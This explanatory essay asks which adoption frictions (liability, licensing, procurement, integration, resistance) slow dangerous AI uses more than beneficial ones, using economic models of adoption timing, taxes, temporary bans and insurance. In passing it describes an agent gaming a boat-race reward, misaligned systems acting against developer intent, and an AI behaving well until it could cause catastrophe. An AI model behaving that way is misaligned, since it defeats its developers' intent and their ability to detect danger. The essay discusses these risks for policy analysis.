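# Which Adoption Frictions Slow Dangerous Uses of AI More Than Beneficial Ones

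## What adoption frictions are and why their selectivity matters

An adoption friction is anything other than a technology's technical ability that delays or prevents its use. Artificial intelligence (AI) faces many such frictions. A hospital may not use a capable diagnostic system because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, and a ministry may spend a year buying software that a start-up could download in a minute. Whether such delays make anyone safer depends on which uses they slow. A month's delay is helpful if it holds back an automated hacking tool, but harmful if it holds back the tool that would have patched the vulnerability being exploited.

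The quantity of interest is the relative delay, which is the delay a friction adds to dangerous uses minus the delay it adds to beneficial ones. If a licensing rule delays hacking tools by twelve months and patching tools by three, the relative delay is nine months and the friction is selective. If the rule delays both by about the same time, the friction is uniform. A uniform friction may give institutions longer to prepare, but it doesn't change the order in which the tools arrive. If the rule delays patching tools more than hacking tools, the relative delay is negative and the friction is perverse.

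### From invention to diffusion

A new AI method reaches the economy in steps. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the development of new methods "invention" and the development of products from them "innovation". Adoption is a person, team or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, sometimes only after firms reorganise or laws change. In an example from a review in the online law journal Jotwell, creating the next version of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool in large numbers is diffusion. Each firm's decision to sign up is an adoption.

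Five frictions can slow adoption. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that a product or its use causes, which makes firms cautious. Approval and licensing rules require permission before a use can begin, as when a regulator must clear a medical device or the law reserves a task for qualified professionals. Procurement rules govern how governments and armed forces buy things. Integration is the work of fitting a system into existing operations, which takes money, time and reorganisation and includes learning when to trust the system. Resistance is reluctance or refusal by workers, customers or the wider public.

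The harms and benefits of an AI capability may arrive at different stages. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They note that a dangerous capability can have consequences before it is widely deployed. A single competent attacker can carry out an attack, but a software patch protects a country only once most of its organisations have installed it. So a friction that slows the average adopter may not slow the few who are most dangerous. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the long gaps between these stages in the past may not hold for AI, because cloud software can reach users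 almost at once.

AI adoption has so far been uneven across industries. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. For the period ending 3 May 2026, the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a rate of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% nationally. The national rate had reached 24.6% by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Comparisons over longer periods are risky because the survey question has changed. The Bureau broadened it in November 2025, and in October 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau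 and "Super Intelligence"*).

These figures offer little evidence that regulation explains the gaps between sectors. Finance is among the most heavily regulated industries and has one of the highest adoption rates. Health care, also heavily regulated, stood at 27.6% in early October in Kent Applied's table, above the national rate, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses corporate spending instead of survey answers, places it behind retail. A bigger problem is that these measures count a bank that drafts emails with AI the same as a bank that lets AI decide on loans. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. A sector can therefore have a high adoption rate even if its firms have not adopted the riskiest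 applications. The Census data also do not cover use by criminal groups.

British data show a similar spread. In a government telephone survey of 3,503 businesses in early 2026, 61% of information and communication firms used AI, compared with 32% of all firms (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Among adopters, 67% cited limited skills or understanding as a barrier. Among firms that had not adopted AI, 65% saw no clear commercial reason to do so or no proof that it would pay off. Neither barrier is obviously related to how dangerous a use is, so both appear to slow harmless and dangerous uses alike, at least among the kinds of firms that answer surveys.

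### Four sources of harm

A deployment can be dangerous in at least four ways, and a friction that helps with one may be useless against another.

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for instance by writing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. In an accident, the system fails without anyone intending harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One input during testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which indicated the diagnosis the tool was supposed to predict.

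A misaligned AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user because it pursues an objective that doesn't match what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent that learned to circle one stretch of a boat-racing game indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. That agent was harmless, but a misaligned system with access to money or infrastructure might not be. Finally, concentration of power occurs when a company, a government or a small group gains so much from its control of AI that nobody else can hold it to account. This can happen without malice, and even when every system works exactly as ordered.

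Limiting who may obtain the most capable models can reduce one risk while increasing another. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that such limits might help to contain a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, but argue that they also increase market concentration. If both claims are right, the restriction is selective against the risk of misalignment but worsens the risk of concentrated power. Its net effect on misuse is harder to judge. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, note that restricted access reduces unauthorised use but also limits the spread of defensive applications. Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic, arguing that motivated adversaries can train their own tools while defenders lose access to systems that find bugs in critical software.

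Removing the friction reverses these effects. Releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, spreads power more widely and gives defenders a tool they can use, but it helps people who intend harm just as much.

Sorting uses of AI into good and bad is difficult because many serve both ends. Corsi and colleagues treat AI as largely neutral between attack and defence, since the pattern recognition that spots an intrusion can also help an intruder avoid detection. In phishing, for example, the attacker scans social media profiles, picks out likely targets and asks for a persuasive email, and none of those steps is malicious on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a model asked to write the email has no information about whether it is for a marketing campaign or a fraud. A friction can therefore rarely act on harmfulness directly.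 It has to act on something that tends to go along with harmfulness, such as who the user is, whether the work happens in the open, or who pays when things go wrong. How selective the friction is depends on how close that connection is.

### The order in which technologies arrive

The idea that timing could matter as much as the technologies themselves comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen (2024) traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to more readers. The online summary *Differential technological development* quotes a later wording of the strategy, which is to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and "accelerate the development of beneficial technologies". Bostrom is mainly concerned with technologies that raise or lower existential risk, the risk of human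 extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

This rests on a rather fatalistic premise, which Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as research does not effectively stop. If that is even roughly true, a ban mostly delays a technology, but people can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that little required vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages, and that if they had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World.

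The preprint *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a proposal for governments, research funders and companies. The journal *Science and Public Policy* published the final version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024). Both versions propose looking at a whole portfolio of technologies, finding the ones that reduce the risks of others, and trying to bring those forward. The model for this is the push for low-emission energy. The approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can influence when it arrives. Sandbrink et al. find both "sometimes viable".

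They name three classes of risk-reducing technology, and Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a fossil-fuel power plant. A defensive technology reduces the danger without changing the risky technology; seat belts and airbags, for example, leave the basic car unchanged. A substitute provides the same benefit at less risk, as solar power can when it replaces coal.

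Most of this concerns what to invent, or what to invent first. *Differential technology development* (2022) connects it to adoption in the abstract of its October 2022 version, which says the approach may still be useful late in the diffusion of a harmful technology. The later abstracts leave that sentence out. Sandberg, however, tells a story in a footnote that shows why adoption deserves attention of its own. In the 1960s the United States began to fit its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks against unauthorised use. The technology existed and was mandatory, but military resentment held back its implementation for many years, and crews may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

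Studying adoption means studying how a technology is used instead of the technology itself. This helps with AI because Sandberg concedes that the differential approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. Nobody can sensibly class a language model as risk-increasing or risk-reducing, but one can at least try to class what a particular bank or army does with it. Safety-relevant adoption is the use of AI to reduce risk, for example to patch software, monitor other AI systems or do safety research. Capability-relevant adoption is use that increases what AI systems can do or how much power people give them. Some uses will be both.

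Adoption also requires more people to cooperate than invention does. A single willing funder can get a protective tool invented even if every other funder misjudges it, which Sandberg counts in favour of the approach. But the tool protects only those who install it, so protecting many people requires many of them to adopt it.

The levers are also more ordinary. They include contracts, courts, purchasing offices and payment systems, most of which existed before AI. Sandberg describes a 2006 US law that left online gambling legal but stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. People could still get around the law, but it prevented the growth of a market aimed at American customers without restricting the technology.

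### Filter or handicap

One expectation is that ordinary caution should slow dangerous applications most, because they also tend to be unreliable, unlawful or hard to insure. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect organisations to demand good performance on minor tasks before they hand over major ones. Clancy argues in *When Technology Goes Bad* that secrecy also slows people who develop technology to do harm, since they must hide their work or be stopped and so can't look for collaborators as openly as others can. That argument is about invention and applies only partly to adoption, because somebody who downloads an open-weight model may not need collaborators.

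The contrary expectation is that friction holds back only the people who comply with it. Sandberg remarks that criminal entrepreneurs are already breaking the law, whereas researchers mostly work openly for institutions that try to obey it, and businesses avoid lawsuits and regulatory uncertainty. The starkest example in that chapter is drug prohibition, which drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs while illegal producers went on finding new compounds and new ways to make them. But illegal drug producers are only one kind of adopter. People who expect friction to filter out dangerous uses usually have in mind a careless company that wants to stay in business, while those who expect it to handicap the law-abiding are thinking of an attacker with no licence to lose. Both could be right about the same friction, which could prevent accidents at the company and leave the attacker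 with slower opponents.

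## How to tell whether a friction is selective

A friction's relative delay depends on which two uses are compared, and it can be positive for one pair and negative for another. Suppose a country requires a security review before any organisation may use an AI agent that probes computer networks for weak points. The numbers are invented. Without the rule, a criminal gang would use the agent to break into hospitals from month 1, a careless start-up would run it on its customers' systems from month 2, and a hospital would use it to find weak points in its own network from month 6. With the rule, the start-up begins in month 14 and the hospital in month 10. The gang, which does not apply for a review, still begins in month 1.

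The rule delays the start-up by twelve months and the hospital by four, so the relative delay between them is eight months and the rule is selective. It also puts the hospital ahead of the start-up, which would otherwise have adopted first. But the rule doesn't delay the gang at all, so the relative delay between the gang and the hospital is minus four months. The rule is perverse in this case because it extends the gang's head start over the hospital from five months to nine.

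A dangerous use can still start before a beneficial one when the relative delay is positive. If the review had delayed the start-up by only six months, the rule would still count as selective, but the start-up would begin in month 8, two months before the hospital.

Researchers cannot observe half of the dates in such a calculation, namely those on which the start-up and the gang would have begun without the rule. They can sometimes estimate the start-up's date from similar firms in a place without the rule, but a gang is unlikely to report its start date in either place. So they often have to predict the sign of the relative delay from how the friction works and whom it affects.

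### Four questions

The first test is whether the friction reaches the actor who would do the harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on AI and cyberattacks, notes that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and making a radiological one requires radioactive material, whereas a cyberattack requires no goods that a government can easily regulate. A control on laboratory supplies can therefore reach a would-be bioterrorist who has downloaded an open-weight model, but it is hard to think of an equivalent control for a hacker with the same model.

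Another sign of selectivity is that the friction's burden rises with the harm. A flat registration fee costs the maker of a spelling checker as much as a firm whose AI approves loans. It stops the least profitable projects, which may not be the most harmful, and it delays harmful uses least if they are unusually lucrative. A fee or testing requirement that increases with the expected damage works better, provided someone can estimate the damage.

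The third question is whether the harmful actor can avoid the friction. A company subject to a law may move the work abroad, describe it as something else, or have too little money for a fine to matter. Avoidance usually takes time and effort, though, so the friction still causes some delay.

The last question is whether the friction also burdens the protective use. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, uses the example of automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a system to find weaknesses that a defender could repair or an attacker could exploit. A rule that restricts such software based on its capabilities will delay both groups, and probably the defenders more, because they are the ones who wait for permission.

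Some of these answers matter more than others. If a friction doesn't reach the harmful actor, or the actor can avoid it without effort, it doesn't delay the harmful use, and the relative delay cannot be positive. Whether the burden rises with the harm matters only among actors who face the friction. The burden on protective uses is then subtracted from the delay to harmful ones. In the invented example, the review reaches the start-up, is hard for it to avoid, and delays the hospital by four months. The review doesn't reach the gang, so the remaining questions don't apply to it.

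### A model of when to adopt

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the question about cost more exact by modeling when each sector of an economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that may turn out to be harmful.

The new technology's quality, QN, grows at a rate gN a year, faster than the old technology's quality, QO, which grows at gO, so QN pulls ahead. A sector that switches produces αQN instead of QO, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector. But the new technology may have harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman use "disaster" to mean the moment when those harms begin. Their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks.

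A disaster is coming with probability μ. If it is coming, it arrives at random at a rate λ, so λ = 0.05 means an average wait of twenty years. From then on, a sector that uses the new technology causes damages of δQN a year, where δ differs between sectors. With probability η, a sector cannot go back to the old technology. The paper's example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to withdraw chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

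Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the speed:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20% and λ is 0.05, μ falls to about 8% after twenty quiet years and about 3% after forty.

Before any disaster, a sector should switch if the extra output now is worth more than the expected loss:

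αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is the gain from switching. On the right, μλ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, which is the old-technology output that the sector could otherwise have gone back to, plus the damages, minus the output that the new technology still produces. Each term is summed over all future years and discounted at a rate ρ. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that δ is at least as large as α, so every sector that can go back after a disaster should do so.

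They then let α and η be the same everywhere, so that sectors differ only in the damage they do. Write q for the logarithm of QN/QO, the quality gap. The level of damages at which the two sides are equal is a threshold L(μ, q), given by their equation 7:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

A sector should adopt once its δ is below L. The threshold rises as μ falls and as the quality gap widens, so the least harmful sectors should go first and the most harmful last. (In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, this is equation 8, and the results called Propositions 7 and 8 below are Propositions 8 and 9.)

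### Too early and in the wrong order

A firm makes the same calculation but counts only its private damages γ, the part of the harm that falls on the firm itself, so γ is never more than δ. The firm therefore adopts once γ is below L, which is too early unless it bears all of the harm.

Sectors can also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation on social media may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Such a sector, with a high δ and a low γ, will be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last.

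Their main illustration uses ρ = 0.04, gO = 0.02, gN = 0.026, λ = 0.05, η = 0.5 and α = 1, with μ = 0.2 and q = 0 at the start. With these values, L is 1.13 in year 20, 2.16 in year 30 and 4.10 in year 40. The two sectors compared here are invented. Sector A has social damages δ = 4 but private damages γ = 1.2, so its firms bear 30% of the harm. Sector B has δ = γ = 1.5, so its firms bear all of it.

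Firms in A adopt when L passes 1.2, in year 20.9, but they should wait until L passes 4, in year 39.6. Firms in B adopt when L passes 1.5, in year 24.3, which is exactly when they should. A therefore adopts almost nineteen years too early. It adopts more than three years before B, although it should adopt about fifteen years after B.

These years depend on assumed values and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman set μ at twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, which was about 10%, and assume damages ranging from one to five times a sector's output. The order is more robust than the dates, because as long as L rises over time, the sector with γ = 1.2 goes before the sector with γ = 1.5, whatever the other parameters are.

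Firms in A adopt too early, and faster technical progress makes that mistake worse. If gN were 3.8% instead of 2.6%, the two values in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, these firms would adopt slightly sooner, around year 19, but should wait until about year 54. Damages grow with the technology's quality, so getting stuck with it does more harm. The result depends on that assumption, because in an appendix that holds damages at a fixed level, faster progress makes earlier adoption optimal.

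### A uniform tax and a temporary ban

If a government charges every sector the same tax for using the new technology, the gain from switching falls by the same amount everywhere. Firms with a higher γ still have a larger expected loss, so firms with a low γ still adopt first. Such a tax can delay adoption but cannot change its order, whatever the tax's size or timing (Proposition 7). It can produce the socially best outcome only if private and social damages rank the sectors in the same way.

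A constant tax equal to 16.7% of QN is just enough to delay sector A's adoption until year 39.6, when it should adopt. But sector B pays the tax too, so it adopts in year 41.9 instead of 24.3. The tax delays A by 18.7 years and B by 17.6, a relative delay of about one year, so it is close to a uniform friction even though it completely corrects A's timing.

A tax tailored to each sector would solve the problem. Acemoglu and Lensman show that it should equal the expected social damages minus the expected private damages. B would pay nothing. A's tax would start at 100% of QN, fall to about 40% by year 21, and reach 16.7% in year 39.6, when A would adopt. But the government would have to know both δ and γ for every sector and keep revising the tax as μ falls.

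Their cruder alternative is for the government to pick a level of social damages and a date, and to bar only sectors above that level from using the new technology until that date. By Proposition 8, some combination of level and date always improves on no regulation, as long as firms bear less than the full harm. In the example, any level between 1.5 and 4 with a date of year 39.6 leaves B unrestricted and makes A wait as long as it should.

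| Policy | A adopts | B adopts | Relative delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | Year 20.9 | Year 24.3 | – |
| Uniform tax of 16.7% of QN | Year 39.6 | Year 41.9 | 1.1 years |
| Ban on A until year 39.6 | Year 39.6 | Year 24.3 | 18.7 years |

The ban can change the order because it depends on δ, while a firm's response to the tax depends on γ. On the four questions, the tax reaches A and A cannot avoid it, but the cost of the tax does not rise with the harm.

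The result in the last row is perfect partly because there are only two sectors. In an economy with many, every sector above the line would have the same release date, which would be too late for some and too early for others. Proposition 8 also shows only that a good ban exists, and a government could easily choose a bad one. A ban requires less information than the tailored tax because the government only has to sort sectors into two groups, but it still has to know roughly where the large social damages are. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, and mention the "high risk" category in the European Union's AI Act as an existing attempt.

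Acemoglu and Lensman call this policy a regulatory sandbox, but the term usually means something else. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the first sandbox opened in 2016, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority let financial companies test new products under supervision, with temporary relief from some of its rules. In Acemoglu and Lensman's version, the sectors "inside the sandbox" are those the ban doesn't cover, and nobody supervises or tests anything. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) uses the word for a policy that lets a developer work freely up to a hard limit. Someone who hears that economists favour sandboxes may therefore expect lighter rules for a few firms, but the policy in Proposition 8 is a temporary ban on the most harmful sectors.

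### Harms that appear only in use

In this model μ falls at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replies that some harms show up only when people use a technology. Testing before release works for drugs and building materials, but less well for a social media algorithm, whose effects depend on how millions of people react to it. Epic's sepsis tool is arguably another example, since its failures came to light only in hospitals.

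Gans's model has two periods and a single planner, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. The expected damage is 1.2 per period, which exceeds the benefit, so a planner who could learn nothing would reject AI. But if full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful and the planner can withdraw it afterwards, a trial brings an average net loss of 0.2 in the first period and a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second. The trial is worthwhile unless the planner cares very little about the future.

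When harms appear only in use and adoption is reversible, learning is a reason to adopt faster. If adoption is irreversible, a planner optimistic enough to adopt on present evidence should adopt more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, as Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude. Even then, a pessimistic planner may want some early adoption in order to learn. The disagreement is therefore about whether a laboratory could detect the harm and whether anyone could reverse the adoption, and both differ from one use to another. Gans's model has no firms and only one rate of adoption, so it cannot show which sector should adopt first.

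Suppose nothing can be learned about sector A while it is under the temporary ban, so μ stays at 20% for A. In equation 7, L then never rises above 3.8, which is below A's damages of 4, however good the technology becomes. A government that applied the formula would therefore keep the ban forever and never find out whether it was necessary.

A small trial is a compromise. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a regulator who can require a developer to release a system to a limited number of users first. In their model, a small trial can be more informative than its size suggests. If 10,000 users are enough to guarantee information, the chance of getting it from a smaller group is that group's share of 10,000 raised to some power below one. With a power of one half, a trial with 100 users has a 10% chance of providing the information. After the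 trial, the regulator decides between a wider release and withdrawal, so the end of the restriction depends on evidence instead of a date. Guerreiro and colleagues see Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a real example.

They also find a weakness in costs that rise with the harm. Developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who cannot see what they believe. A developer who thinks a disaster is almost impossible will hardly react to a tax on the damage it would do. Even a tax that matches the true harm can therefore fail to slow the developers who most underestimate that harm, and liability may fail in the same way.

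Waiting for bad news can also fail when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis of such harms, each quiet year makes the developer slightly more confident, perhaps confident enough to carry on when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the worst case, a simple tax on development does nothing to prevent this, so they favour a hard limit. Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows for learning both by waiting and by use. It recommends a cap on how far a technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how or what the firm is learning, but it still assumes that the regulator can observe and stop the firm.

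### Attackers and protective uses

Every adopter in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is a firm that seeks profit and obeys the government. A criminal who uses AI to attack others bears little or none of the damage, so γ is close to zero. Under the general formula in their appendix, an adopter with γ = 0 switches as soon as the new technology is better than the old one. In the example, this happens immediately after the start, about twenty years before sector A switches. The uniform tax of 16.7% would delay this adopter until year 30, but only if it paid the tax.

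The temporary ban does little to stop attackers either, because it restricts only certain sectors, and an attacker can use a tool made for another sector, such as an ordinary email assistant. Years without incident are also less reassuring, because an attacker can choose when to strike. Adding malicious actors to the model therefore weakens its case for gradual adoption wherever the law-abiding adopters are also the potential victims. Their delay no longer yields much information, and it leaves them exposed for longer.

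The model also leaves out protective uses. Each sector's damages depend only on whether that sector has adopted the technology, so no sector can make another safer. Suppose a sector C had monitoring tools that cut A's damages from 4 to 2. A should then adopt in year 28.8 instead of year 39.6, so a friction that blocked C would delay A's useful adoption by almost eleven years. If A were unregulated, its firms would adopt in year 20.9 regardless, and blocking C would double the damage they did in a disaster. A tax that looks uniform across sectors can therefore be counterproductive when one of them is protective. Acemoglu and Lensman make a related point in their conclusion, where they say that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse.

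Protections may also arrive more slowly than the dangers they guard against, even if a friction applies equally to both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do AI research, suggests that safety work may be harder to speed up than capabilities work because safety is harder to measure.

Delay can help protection catch up, but only if someone uses the time to build it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a leading AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. One kind of pause moves all the computing power to serving customers, which stops both safety and capability research and leaves the models already in use as dangerous as before. Another kind stops capability research and moves the freed computing power to safety research. Both pauses could delay dangerous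 capabilities by the same amount, but only the second builds any protection.

Whether the second kind works depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan describes a scenario with numbers based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a company has 30 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Building it at full speed would take 18 months, and the company can delay another 12 before a rival might catch up. To keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a fixed ceiling, the company needs enough safety knowledge to reduce the final model's danger by a factor of about 57. That would take at least 17.2 months, even with all its computing power on safety research. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, the company cannot both stay under the ceiling and meet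 the deadline, however it uses the delay.

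## Liability and insurance

Liability can achieve some of what Acemoglu and Lensman's tailored tax would, without requiring the government to know every sector's damages in advance. A court measures a loss after it happens and orders whoever caused it to pay. A firm that expects such orders counts the likely payments as a cost when deciding whether to use an AI system.

In the two-sector example, if victims could recover the 70% of the harm that sector A's firms did not bear, those firms would wait as long as they should, and sector B's timing would not change. The relative delay would be the same as under the temporary ban, but no official would have to decide in advance which sector was dangerous.

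This assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under negligence, the more common rule for accidents, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence gives firms a reason to be careful, but a careful firm pays nothing for any harm it causes anyway, so it may still adopt too early.

### When victims can collect

The example also assumes that every victim sues and recovers the whole loss. A more realistic estimate of what a strictly liable firm expects to pay each year is:

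expected liability = p × c × min(D, W)

Here p is the yearly chance of the harm, c is the chance that the victims identify the firm and win, D is the damage, and W is the most the firm could pay, including any insurance. Society's expected loss is p × D. The firm's expected payment equals that loss only if victims always win and the firm can pay for all the damage.

For many deliberate harms, c is close to zero. The victim of a phishing email rarely learns who sent it, let alone which model wrote it, whereas a patient usually knows which hospital treated her. So liability does little to slow criminals unless it leads a legitimate company to guard its product against them.

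Even when everyone involved is known, AI can blur who was at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases where a generative AI system contributed to unintended harm, such as a loss of data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself, and 36% of them put some of it on the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. This shift can matter because under the strictest American rule, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing.

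Liability also cannot compensate for some losses. Human extinction would leave nobody to collect damages, and if AI-generated disinformation corrupted an election, few voters could prove an individual loss.

Liability also makes firms pay for the harm they cause without rewarding them for the harm they prevent. Suppose a tool that patches computer networks causes crashes costing $5 million a year but prevents infections that would have cost non-customers $20 million. The tool's maker is liable for the $5 million and earns nothing from the $20 million. Courts may also be biased against new technology. In a review of earlier research, Galasso and Luo (2024) cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. A hospital that follows common practice therefore faces fairly little legal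 risk, even if a new system would have saved more patients.

### A firm that cannot pay for a catastrophe

A judgment-proof firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion wants to deploy an AI agent that would earn it $100 million a year. The agent could cause an ordinary accident or, much less often, a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that victims always win their lawsuits.

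| Event | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $500 billion | $500 million | $10 million |
| Both | – | – | $501 million | $11 million |

The firm deploys the agent because it expects to gain $89 million a year, although the expected cost to society is five times the profit. It counts all of the damage from the ordinary accident but only 2% of the damage from the catastrophe, because it can't lose more than the $10 billion it has. Its calculation would be the same if the catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage instead of $500 billion.

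The same limit distorts a firm's safety decisions. A precaution costing $20 million a year that halved the chance of catastrophe would save society $250 million a year but the firm only $5 million, so the firm would not buy it. A measure that reduced the damage from $500 billion to $50 billion would be worth $450 million a year to society and nothing to the firm.

A solvent hospital whose diagnostic system does $12 million of expected harm a year pays for all of it, so its expected bill is higher than this firm's, even though the firm's agent is over forty times as harmful. Liability discourages dangerous uses more than safer ones when the user could afford the worst outcome. Once the worst outcome exceeds what a firm owns, making that outcome worse adds nothing to the firm's bill, and the burden falls disproportionately on moderately risky users with assets to lose.

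The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion, which helps, but a company's market value is likely to collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims need to collect. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several other reasons why AI developers might take too little care even if they could pay. They are racing for market share, some may expect a government bailout, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. A serious accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and the company responsible would bear only part of that damage.

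### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

One response to the problem is to collect some of the money before a catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused an uninsurable disaster. The firm would in effect pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it caused.

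In the example, $490 million of the expected yearly cost of catastrophe falls on other people. If the only warnings are ordinary accidents with a 1% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages for each accident would have to be $49 billion. That is almost five times what the firm is worth, so the firm is judgment-proof against the punitive damages too. If such accidents had a 50% chance of happening each year, punitive damages of $980 million for each would be enough, and the firm could pay. The proposal therefore works best when warning accidents are frequent. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would cause no warning accidents.

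Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $980 million award would be 9.8 times the compensation, and the $49 billion award 490 times. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. And a company facing such an award would have a strong reason to conceal its near misses, the events safety researchers most need to hear about.

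Compulsory insurance increases W instead. Suppose the law required the firm to carry $50 billion of cover for catastrophes. Together with the firm's own $10 billion, this would raise its expected cost of catastrophe from $10 million to at least $60 million a year, mostly in premiums. The precaution that halves the risk would now save the firm $30 million, so it would be worth buying for $20 million, provided the insurer noticed it and reduced the premium. The firm would still deploy the agent, because others would bear most of the expected cost to society, now $251 million.

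Insurance can also make firms less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by making customers bear part of the loss, setting premiums according to risk, monitoring customers and refusing to cover those who ignore safety standards. Trout reports that insurers' record in other industries is mixed. Some have paid for safety research and enforced private safety codes, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information.

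Trout thinks insurers could reduce harm most where accidents are catastrophic and the victims are outsiders, because outsiders, unlike a company's customers, cannot take their business elsewhere. He favours requiring a few major AI developers to carry insurance for catastrophes only. The insurer would be specialised and ideally a mutual, owned by the companies it insures, so each developer would have a reason to watch the others. He would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because that company would then be paying for its accidents with its own money. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, which he says did not fund the research.

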